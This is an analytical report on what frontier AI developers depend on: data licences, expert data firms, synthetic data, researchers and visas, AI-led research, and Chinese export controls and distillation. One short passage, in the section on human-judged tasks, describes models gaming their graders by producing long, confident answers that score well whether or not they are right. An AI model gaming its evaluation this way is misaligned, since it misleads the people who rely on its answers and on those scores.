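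An order to destroy a model would hurt a developer far more than damages. American courts can order the destruction of illegal copies, but it isn't settled whether a model counts as one. In November 2025 a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, while the High Court in London found that an image model didn't store copies of its training pictures. If more courts agreed with the Munich court, a copyright owner could in effect withdraw data that a developer had already used.

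### What a licence costs

A developer can avoid the legal risk by buying a licence. Companies rarely publish their prices, but the press has reported some.

| Licence | Reported price |
|---|---|
| News Corp to OpenAI, 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| Reddit to Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| *New York Times* to Amazon, 2025 | $20–25 million a year |
| HarperCollins to Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years |

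At HarperCollins's price, licensing all the books in the Anthropic settlement would cost about $2.4 billion for three years, or $800 million a year. That is about 2 per cent of Anthropic's annual spending on computing, at its third-quarter rate. A large developer could afford it, but a start-up probably couldn't.

A single publisher has little bargaining power over training, because a model trained without its articles would probably be only slightly worse. Publishers would have more power if they acted together. More than 40 organisations, including the *New York Times*, AFP and *The Economist*, have joined SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*).

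Training rights are disappearing from publishers' deals with AI companies, according to a count by Rob Kelly described in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Publishers increasingly sell current articles that a chatbot can look up while it answers. Yahoo recently took the first licence in a scheme that pays publishers more when an AI product displays their work than when it only uses the work to check a fact, according to Deck's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (2026). Google, however, reportedly wants broader licences that include training, according to MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026).

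The market for news is still growing. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, reported that Anthropic, which had long relied on fair use, bought its first news licence in November, from AP. Condé Nast signed a multi-year deal with Meta the same month, according to Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. Some lawsuits also end in deals. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its case against OpenAI with a commercial agreement, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*. A developer can keep old articles indefinitely, but it needs new ones to tell its users about current events.

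### Experts for hire

Paying people to write text can't replace the web. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers instead pay experts for small amounts of material that the web lacks.

Surge AI and Mercor are two of the main firms that arrange this work. Suppose a developer wants its model to give better tax advice. One of these firms finds tax lawyers, tests them and hires them on short contracts. A lawyer writes a realistic question, a good answer and a rubric, which lists what a grader should look for, such as the correct filing deadline. Another lawyer checks the work. The developer then has its model attempt the question many times, has a second model grade the attempts against the rubric, and trains the first model to give answers more like those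 that scored well.

In October 2025 Mercor said it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That comes to about $550 million a year across all its customers, a small fraction of what developers spend on computing. The firm's most valuable asset is its pool of tested workers, but they can also sign up with a competitor.

Scale AI, an older firm of this kind, prepared data for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to Cen and colleagues. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale could still do the same work, so how its other customers reacted is a useful test of how much they depended on it.

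Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year, but within days it was talking to Scale's competitors, Reuters reported. OpenAI also left, although it said it had begun reducing the work months earlier. In July Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14 per cent of its staff. Google released its next main model, Gemini 3, in November, so changing suppliers can't have delayed it for long.

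Google already used several other data firms, which made the switch easier, though no public figures show whether the quality of its data suffered. Even Meta's researchers reportedly kept buying data from Surge and Mercor. Instructions to data workers can reveal what a developer wants its next model to do, so customers had good reason to leave a firm that a rival partly owned. Anthropic runs a similar risk by renting computers from Google, but it stays because it couldn't find as many accelerators elsewhere.

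Developers also buy practice environments for their models. One might be a copy of an online shop where a model has to return an item, with a program that checks whether the model succeeded. In September 2025 *The Information* reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Environments are software, so a developer with good coding models can build many itself, and buying them mainly saves time.

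### Can models make their own data?

Models can easily produce enough text to train on. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year. But a model trained on its own output may learn nothing new and may forget some of what it had learned.

Shumailov and colleagues described this forgetting, called model collapse, in 2023. Suppose one document in a million mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency writes a million documents. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

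(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

A new model trained only on documents written by an earlier model cannot learn a fact that none of them mentions. Each generation loses more rare facts and unusual ways of writing, and the output becomes more uniform.

Model collapse depends on discarding the original human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two ways of training successive generations of a simple statistical model. When each generation's output replaced the old data, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations. The error never exceeded about 1.6 times its starting level when the output was added to all the earlier data instead. They also found that language models avoided collapse when the original data stayed in the training set.

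Developers have kept their old text, so they can probably avoid model collapse. Copies of the web from before ChatGPT have become more valuable because newer pages contain a lot of model-written text. A developer that starts collecting now has to separate that text from human writing or train on both.

A model trained on synthetic data can avoid collapse without gaining new knowledge. For example, a model can rephrase a web page in several ways so that the next model trains on the same facts in different wording. This can work better than repeating the page, but it adds no facts. A weaker developer can learn from a stronger one's outputs, as some Chinese developers reportedly do with American models, but the leading developer has no stronger model to copy. Patel and Han note that the big developers use synthetic data widely, but leave open whether it can make up for a shortage of human text.

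### When a program can check the answer

In mathematics and programming, new information can come from a checker. The developer gives the model a problem, collects many attempts, runs a program that tests each answer, and adjusts the weights to make the successful approaches more likely. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

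A model that solves a problem only 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one solution in 256 attempts. Training on that solution, which no person had to write, should make the model succeed more often, and it can then move on to harder problems.

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its AlphaGeometry learned to prove geometry theorems by training on problems and proofs that a program had generated. For such tasks, a developer could keep improving its models for a long time even if it lost every outside supplier of data.

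A developer that replaces human solutions with trial and error would still need its old text, because the method fails if the model's chance of success (p) is zero. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that pre-training gives a model its knowledge and later training helps the model use it. The method also uses a lot of computing power, since most of the 256 attempts fail. The developer therefore depends less on data suppliers and more on accelerator suppliers.

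### When only a person can judge

No program can check whether a legal strategy is wise or a novel is good. Optimists reply that judging is usually easier than doing, so a model may be able to recognise a better answer than it can write. Developers already train models on criticism written by other models, and one expert's rubric can guide thousands of attempts. Some habits models learn from mathematics, such as checking each step, may also carry over to other work.

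The main objection is that a model learns to produce whatever its grader scores highly. If the grader gives higher scores to long and confident answers, the model will produce them whether or not they are right. A grader built from a similar model is also likely to miss the same errors as the model it grades. Experts can find such errors, but they have to keep checking because the model finds new ways to score well. For some decisions, such as whether one company should buy another, even experts may not know the right answer for years.

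Developers still pay experts, which suggests that model graders aren't yet good enough by themselves. If developers could no longer hire experts, their models' progress in law, medicine and writing would probably slow within months, while progress in mathematics and programming would slow much less. But the Scale episode suggests that losing one firm that supplies experts would matter little, because developers could still hire them through other firms.

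Experts and graders can't supply facts that nobody has discovered yet. A model can't learn whether a new drug works by grading its own answers. Somebody has to run a trial, and the developer needs access to the results. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will eventually have to learn from their own experiments to know more about the world than people do. To do this without outside help, a developer would need laboratories as well as data centres.

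## Researchers and engineers

A developer can't stockpile researchers as it can chips or text. In California, courts won't enforce agreements not to compete, so a researcher can resign and immediately start work for a competitor. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing staff to stay out of the industry for up to a year.

When a researcher leaves, much of what they know stays behind in code, written results and colleagues' memories, so the new employer can gain more than the old one loses. Some of the most useful knowledge is about what doesn't work, because a researcher who has seen ideas fail can save a competitor the computing power needed to test them. Trade-secret law forbids people to take files or disclose confidential methods, but it can hardly stop them from avoiding approaches they have seen fail.

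Governments can also restrict where researchers work by refusing visas to foreigners or stopping their own citizens from leaving. Either can affect a developer quickly because so few people do this work. DeepSeek listed 197 authors on its V3 paper, including 30 who labelled data, and OpenAI listed 265 for its o1 model, according to *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025).

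### Where top researchers trained

The best-known count of AI researchers by country is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), by the think tank MacroPolo. It covers researchers who had papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, in 2019 or 2022. NeurIPS accepted between a fifth and a quarter of submissions, so MacroPolo treats these researchers as roughly the top 20 per cent of the field. The report records where they worked and where they took their first degree, which it uses as a proxy for country of origin.

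| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working outside their home country | 55% | 42% |

Among authors at American institutions, the share with a first degree from China rose from 27 per cent to 38 per cent, a figure that KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* also cites. The United States therefore came to rely more on Chinese graduates, even as a smaller proportion of them went there. In 2022, Chinese graduates at American institutions made up 42% × 38% ≈ 16 per cent of all authors, or about a third of the authors with Chinese degrees. In 2019 they also made up about 16 per cent of all authors, but more than half of those with Chinese degrees. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang,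 2025) puts the 2019 share at 56 per cent, close to the result of the same calculation.

NeurIPS accepted almost twice as many papers in 2022 as in 2019, so the number of Chinese graduates doing this work in America probably went up, but the number in China went up much faster.

These figures are four years old and are a rough guide to frontier developers, which publish much less than universities do. A conference paper is also weak evidence that its author can keep a training run going on 100,000 accelerators. But what is known about the developers supports the same conclusion. When Meta announced the first 11 recruits to its new AI laboratory in June 2025, all were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to the *New York Times*.

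### Who stays, and who never came

Sheehan, who worked on the first Talent Tracker, and Zhuang followed up the tracker's 2019 sample of 675 researchers. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and worked in the United States. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to China and three had gone elsewhere, a loss of about 2.3 per cent a year. With only 100 people, the share who stayed could be off by several percentage points, but it fits older evidence. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* cites a finding that nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed American AI doctorates through 2018 stayed at least five years.

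It is a little surprising that so many Chinese researchers have stayed in the United States, because they have had plenty of reasons to leave. Since 2018 they have faced long waits for visa renewals and accusations of spying, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

The average doesn't show how much one departure can matter. One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. The sample also covers only people who were already in America in 2019, so it can't show whether a student finishing a degree in Beijing today would want to move there.

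The careers of DeepSeek's staff suggest that many Chinese students now see no need to go abroad. Zegart and Johnston, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of the people credited on the company's five main papers from January 2024 to February 2025. Of the 201 whose affiliations they could find, 111 had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for only one year.

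The study's data came from OpenAlex, an automated catalogue of research papers, which can easily confuse two people with the same name. The study lists a Wenfeng Liang among those who moved back and forth between China and the United States, but DeepSeek's founder, who has that name, isn't known to have worked in America. It also places some authors at American hospitals, which is unlikely for people building a language model in China. Mistakes like these add foreign experience that people never had, so the share of DeepSeek's authors who never left China is probably higher than the study's 55 per cent. The study also counts data labellers and business staff as well as researchers.

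In an update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, Johnston and Zegart (2026) found that 70.3 per cent of the DeepSeek contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China. They present this as a loss to the United States. But a sample drawn from a Chinese company's papers will consist mostly of people in China, just as Sheehan and Zhuang, who started with people in America, found that most had stayed. The two results are compatible. American institutions have kept most of the Chinese researchers they attracted, and a Chinese developer can now fill most of a frontier team without those researchers.

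American developers are therefore more exposed to immigration policy than Chinese ones. If DeepSeek lost every recruit with American experience, it would still have most of its staff, but it would lose some of its most-cited authors.

### The $100,000 visa

The H-1B is the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. Companies enter a lottery for 85,000 new ones a year. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B workers. Barnes & Thornburg's *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision* explains that the fee generally applied to people who needed a visa from a consulate abroad. A developer would usually not have owed the fee for an Indian student finishing a doctorate at Stanford, but would have owed it for the same person hired from a laboratory in Paris.

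Judges have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B visa application fee is legal. In December 2025 one upheld it against a challenge from the US Chamber of Commerce (Mekelburg, 2025, *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa application fee upheld by judge*). On 8 June 2026 another struck it down as a tax that Congress had never authorised, in a case brought by 20 Democratic state attorneys general. A federal appeals court in Boston refused on 24 July to suspend that ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*), so the government could no longer collect the fee (Littler, *Appellate Court Pauses $100,000 H-1B Fee Policy*).

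Trump extended the requirement to 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026), although the courts were still blocking it at the time (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026). The law firm Fredrikson doesn't expect a final decision from the Boston court until 2027, and the Supreme Court may then take the case.

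A second fee, proposed in August 2026, could matter more to AI developers. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for every H-1B petition that counts towards the annual limit. According to McKenzie, a science policy reporter, universities wouldn't pay the fee, but companies would have to pay it for foreigners with advanced degrees from American universities. Many of the Chinese researchers in the Talent Tracker reached American companies by that route, which the 2025 fee mostly didn't affect.

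Frontier developers can afford either fee. For Anthropic, 500 of the proposed fees would cost about as much as half a day of computing at its third-quarter rate of about $75,000 a minute. A start-up with ten employees would find the fee much harder to pay. Anthropic's best recruits may also qualify for the O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual limit. Delays are a bigger problem for large developers than the fees, because they can't pay to recover the months a researcher spends waiting abroad.

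The clearest reported effect on hiring is in a different industry, Indian IT services. Companies there cut their new H-1B registrations and relied more on transfers, extensions and local staff, according to Business Standard's *H-1B costs soar, prompting Indian IT companies to rethink US hiring* (2026). Bramwell's *H-1B Visa Workers are Fed Up and Abandoning American Tech Jobs* (November 2026) described fees and delays pushing some workers at companies such as Google and IBM to leave the country, but it doesn't establish how many of them were AI researchers. Nobody has published a measurement of the fee's effect on hiring at frontier developers. The warning that America will run short of AI researchers is still a prediction, but a reasonable one given the falling share of Chinese graduates who go there.

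### China's limits on travel

The Chinese government has tried to keep AI researchers in the country. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had handed their passports to the company's owner. In March 2026, according to the *Financial Times*, China stopped two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it reviewed Meta's purchase of their business.

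There are no public figures on how many people these limits affect or whether the limits have changed anyone's choice of employer. The limits could work against China in the long run. A Chinese researcher abroad who fears losing the right to travel has one more reason not to go home, and a researcher in China may decide to leave before becoming important enough for officials to notice.

### What a developer loses when a team leaves

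In the summer of 2025 Meta was behind its competitors and tried to catch up by hiring their staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. The *New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years.

Such offers look less strange when compared with the cost of the machines. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion. A researcher who made that spending 0.1 per cent more productive would be worth $72 million a year, slightly more than Deitke's reported pay. Nobody can know beforehand which researchers will do that, so Meta was paying for a chance at such a gain.

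At least ten researchers left OpenAI for Meta that summer. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, had helped to create ChatGPT and became chief scientist of Meta's new laboratory. OpenAI still released GPT-5 in August, but this is weak evidence that it could spare them, since most of the work on the model was done before they left. However, OpenAI was still one of the leading developers more than a year later. It reportedly gave special bonuses to about 1,000 employees, so Meta's offers raised pay even for people who had no intention of moving.

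A developer can estimate the direct loss from a team's departure the same way as for a lost cloud provider. If a team does 10 per cent of the developer's useful research and takes nine months to replace, the developer loses 7.5 per cent of a year's useful research. The loss is larger if other teams are waiting for the team's results, and smaller if colleagues can finish the work from its notes.

Departures can hurt a small company more because it has fewer researchers left. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 and raised $2 billion within months, largely on the reputation of her team. One co-founder left for Meta in October 2025, and two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. These departures hurt Thinking Machines, whose main asset was a small group of well-known researchers, much more than Meta's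 hiring hurt OpenAI.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Their departure probably did little immediate harm to OpenAI, which released ChatGPT without them in 2022. But Anthropic has since become one of OpenAI's main competitors for customers, accelerators and staff. Measuring OpenAI's dependence on these researchers by the output it lost when they left would miss nearly all of this effect.

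Founding a competitor has become harder since then because a new laboratory has to rent far more computing power to reach the frontier, but investors will still fund a good team to try. In the year after Meta's hiring campaign, Yann LeCun left Meta and David Silver left Google DeepMind, and each founded a laboratory that pursues approaches other than building larger language models.

Researchers have the most leverage when they threaten to leave together. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. The board reinstated him within five days. OpenAI could have replaced any one of these employees, but not 700 of them quickly enough to remain a frontier developer.

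### How much of the work AI now does

If AI could do the research, resignations and visa rules would threaten developers less. In a securities filing described by Infobae in October 2026, Anthropic gave two measures of how far this has gone: Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and the amount of code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

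This measures who wrote the code, and leaves out who decided what it should do and who noticed that it was wrong. It also counts a long routine program for more than a short one that contains a new idea. Even if all the extra code were useful, research wouldn't go 45 times faster, because writing code is only part of the job. If coding takes up a fraction f of the work and becomes s times faster, then

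overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If half of the work (f) is done 45 times as fast (s), the whole job goes a little under twice as fast. The researchers' other tasks, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results, then take up nearly all of their time.

Anthropic's second measure covers more of the job. In September 2026, the company estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised the work Claude led, so the figure doesn't mean that Anthropic could do without a quarter of its staff. Anthropic's own models rated the work for the estimate, and they may overrate work done by another copy of Claude. But a consistent bias wouldn't easily explain a rise of more than 25 percentage points in six months. The estimate also doesn't show whether the work Claude led included the hardest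 decisions.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly tested how well models and human experts choose experiments. It gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to models and 24 experts, and compared how efficiently they used computing power. Each participant designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison.

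Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each of eight tasks. This is a demanding standard, because the best attempts could come from different experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that they passed the best human attempts around the middle of 2026.

TasteVal is strong evidence that AI can now do some of the work that developers pay their researchers most for. But its participants received their tasks, while a head of research has to decide which problems deserve a year's effort and when to give one up. A developer's own staff, working on a problem they had studied for years, might also have done better than TasteVal's experts. Human judgement about which problems to pursue is probably still scarce, but an advantage that would disappear if models improved over the next year isn't worth much.

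### From salaries to accelerators

Replacing researchers with AI makes a developer more dependent on computing power. The models need accelerators to run on, and because they can propose experiments much faster than people can, they also need more accelerators to test their ideas. Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators for research and runs 10,000 copies of a model, each using two accelerators. The copies would take up 20,000 accelerators, leaving 80,000 for experiments.

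Better judgement offsets some of this. A researcher who is 2.3 times as efficient gets the same result with about 43 per cent of the experimental computing power. In the example, that would free more accelerators than the copies use, if the advantage held outside TasteVal's tasks. A developer would probably use the freed accelerators for more experiments, however, because its competitors would do the same.

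Handing most research to AI also makes losing a cloud provider more damaging, because the developer loses most of its research capacity along with its computing power. Human researchers could still analyse old results, write code and plan for when access returned. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX will allow either company to leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If Anthropic relied on AI for much of its research by then, SpaceX's departure could also reduce its ability to do research.

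## Chinese developers under export controls

Chinese developers have lost several suppliers that they couldn't replace, which hasn't yet happened to any American frontier developer. Since 2022 the US government has restricted Chinese developers' purchases of advanced accelerators, then Chinese chipmakers' purchases of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and most recently developers' use of accelerators located outside China. These controls are the best real-world test of what happens when a state withholds an input from AI developers, but their effects are hard to isolate because the US government kept changing the rules and a lot of hardware reached China anyway.

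### The rules since 2022

| Date | What the US government did | What Chinese buyers could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for chips that were both very fast and quick to exchange data | The H800, an H100 with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Dropped the test for connection speed | The much slower H20 |
| December 2024 | Required licences for HBM | H20s, which came with HBM inside |
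| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Existing stock, smuggled chips and rented ones |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | The H20, until Beijing restricted imports |
| January 2026 | Began judging H200 applications case by case | A few H200s, since Beijing refused most |
| November 2026 | Required licences to supply foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Small amounts of rented capacity, or more with a licence |

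Nvidia designed the H800 to fall just outside the 2022 limits, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The 2023 rule ended those sales. It also required a licence to sell controlled chips to certain foreign-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then offered the H20. It does about 15 per cent as much arithmetic as an H100, but its faster memory makes it quite good at running finished models. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, equal to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

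The H200 is a much better chip. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States had approved for China. In 2026 the official in charge of US export controls pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But Beijing turned away most deliveries, apparently to build demand for Chinese chips, and Nvidia said on 17 November that it would stop selling the H200 in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

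The latest rule took effect two days later. It covers data centres anywhere outside the United States that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Those already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

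The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For one chip,

total processing performance = trillions of calculations per second × bits per number

An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, which counts as 15,832 units, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, an H100 does about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. At 30 per cent of that speed, 758 H100s would need 14 years to complete the 10²⁶ calculations of a recent frontier run.

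### Chips without EUV machines

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, so SMIC, China's largest foundry, has to print its finest layers with older machines. To make lines too fine for a single exposure, SMIC prints a set of wider lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each. Repeating the process gives four walls per line. SMIC then uses more exposures to cut the walls to the right lengths, and each exposure has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres.

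Suppose a processor has ten very fine layers, and SMIC needs four exposures for each where TSMC needs one. If each of the 30 extra exposures ruins 1 per cent of the remaining dies, about 74 per cent (0.99³⁰) survive, before counting other defects. The machines also spend four times as long on those layers, so a factory of the same size produces fewer wafers.

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that about 40 per cent of the AI processors made for Huawei worked, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. No reliable public figure exists for the current yield. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* says SMIC can make chips no more advanced than the 7nm and early 5nm generations, which TSMC began mass-producing in 2018 and 2020. It also lists SMIC and TSMC as makers of the main die in Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei had obtained TSMC dies through an intermediary, so some Huawei accelerators contained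 processors made in Taiwan.

Chinese engineers are also trying to build an EUV machine. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had a prototype that produced EUV light but hadn't yet made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even 2030 would be fast, since ASML took 13 years to get from its first demonstration machines to mass production.

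Memory is a more immediate problem. Huawei stocked up on foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls, and CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, is trying to produce its own. Futurum puts Chinese HBM one generation behind and expects China to catch up on the newest kind in 2028. Epoch AI considers HBM the key bottleneck in Huawei's production and doesn't expect Chinese factories to expand fast enough for Huawei to catch Nvidia by 2030. Epoch AI's more pessimistic view seems better supported, since even Samsung, with unrestricted access to equipment, was slow to get its twelve-layer stacks approved.

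Estimates of Huawei's output differ, but all of them are small.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share of AI chips, 2025 | roughly 6% |
| Huawei's computing output compared with Nvidia's, 2026 | under 4% |
| Huawei's output compared with all US production, 2026 | 1–2% |
| Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's, 2028, without foreign memory | about 1% |

The first two figures and the last come from Epoch AI, and the third from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Feith cites. Huawei's share of chips is higher than its share of computing power because each chip is weak. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950, Huawei's best chip, at roughly half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

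Huawei reportedly expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, 2026). Nvidia now makes $12 billion in sales about every nine days.

### Many weak chips in place of a few strong ones

According to TechCentral, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said there was "no need to worry" about American restrictions because Huawei could link its chips into clusters that match its rivals' products. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips with a fast optical network. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system did about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's cabinet of 72 GPUs but drew almost four times the power, or about 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation. The extra electricity use is less of a problem for China than for most countries.

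*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum post about a Huawei paper, argues that systems like CloudMatrix could in principle rival Nvidia's for one to three years, ignoring cost and assuming that everything works. But clustering makes each machine faster without increasing the total supply of chips. Huawei is short of accelerators, and CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many as the Nvidia cabinet. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

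A single large training run on Chinese chips looks feasible, though slow. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If each accelerator were half as fast as an H100, and training used 30 per cent of that speed, a cluster of that size would complete 10²⁶ calculations in about five months. Meanwhile, the developer would need other machines for experiments and for users.

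Poor software slows the work further. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips whenever they can get them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of one DeepSeek model, and that DeepSeek still served most of its users on Western hardware at the time.

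### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Smugglers usually have a company in a third country order servers and ship them on to China. In the largest American case so far, prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to such a company.

Epoch AI estimated in two ways how much computing power had been smuggled into China. It used indictments and press investigations to count chips that left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each probably sold. The methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the computing power in China and about as much as xAI had.

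The 90 per cent interval for smuggled computing power runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. China had about 1.2 million more from legal imports and its own factories, so the interval implies that smuggled chips made up between 19 and 57 per cent of the total. Trade figures at least suggest that smuggling is taking place. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

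Renting computing power abroad was simpler and, until November, mostly legal. A Chinese developer would send its code and data to a data centre in a country such as Malaysia, and the accelerators never crossed the border. According to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), capacity rented abroad makes up an estimated 23 per cent of China's computing power in 2026, and South-East Asia supplies about two-thirds of that capacity. Some data-centre operators depend heavily on Chinese customers. DayOne, a Singaporean company, got 69 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance, according to *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* ("US to block China's use of AI chips abroad") (황, 2026).

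The new rule had effects within weeks. Nvidia told partners in South-East Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Rents for Nvidia's B300 fell, and one broker said Asian data centres were "trying to broker it into the US", according to Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026). If they succeed, American developers will gain some of the capacity that Chinese developers lose.

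Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, fell behind schedule on its next model. Moonshot warned that losing overseas computing capacity could stretch the time between its major models from six months to more than a year. Nvidia chips abroad had been decisive for Kimi K3, and Kimi K4 might not come until mid-2027, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) ("GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will probably come later").

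### Learning from American models

Chinese developers also depend on American ones for a kind of training data. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer then doesn't have to pay experts or run long searches for good solutions. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

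On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. During talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. One American official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

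The known figures support the more modest view. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Even at 5,000 tokens each, that comes to 80 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of the 18 trillion that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use by the rule of thumb given earlier. That is too little text to build a base model, but a few million good worked solutions could still improve a model a lot in post-training. The total may also be higher, because Anthropic could count only the accounts it had detected.

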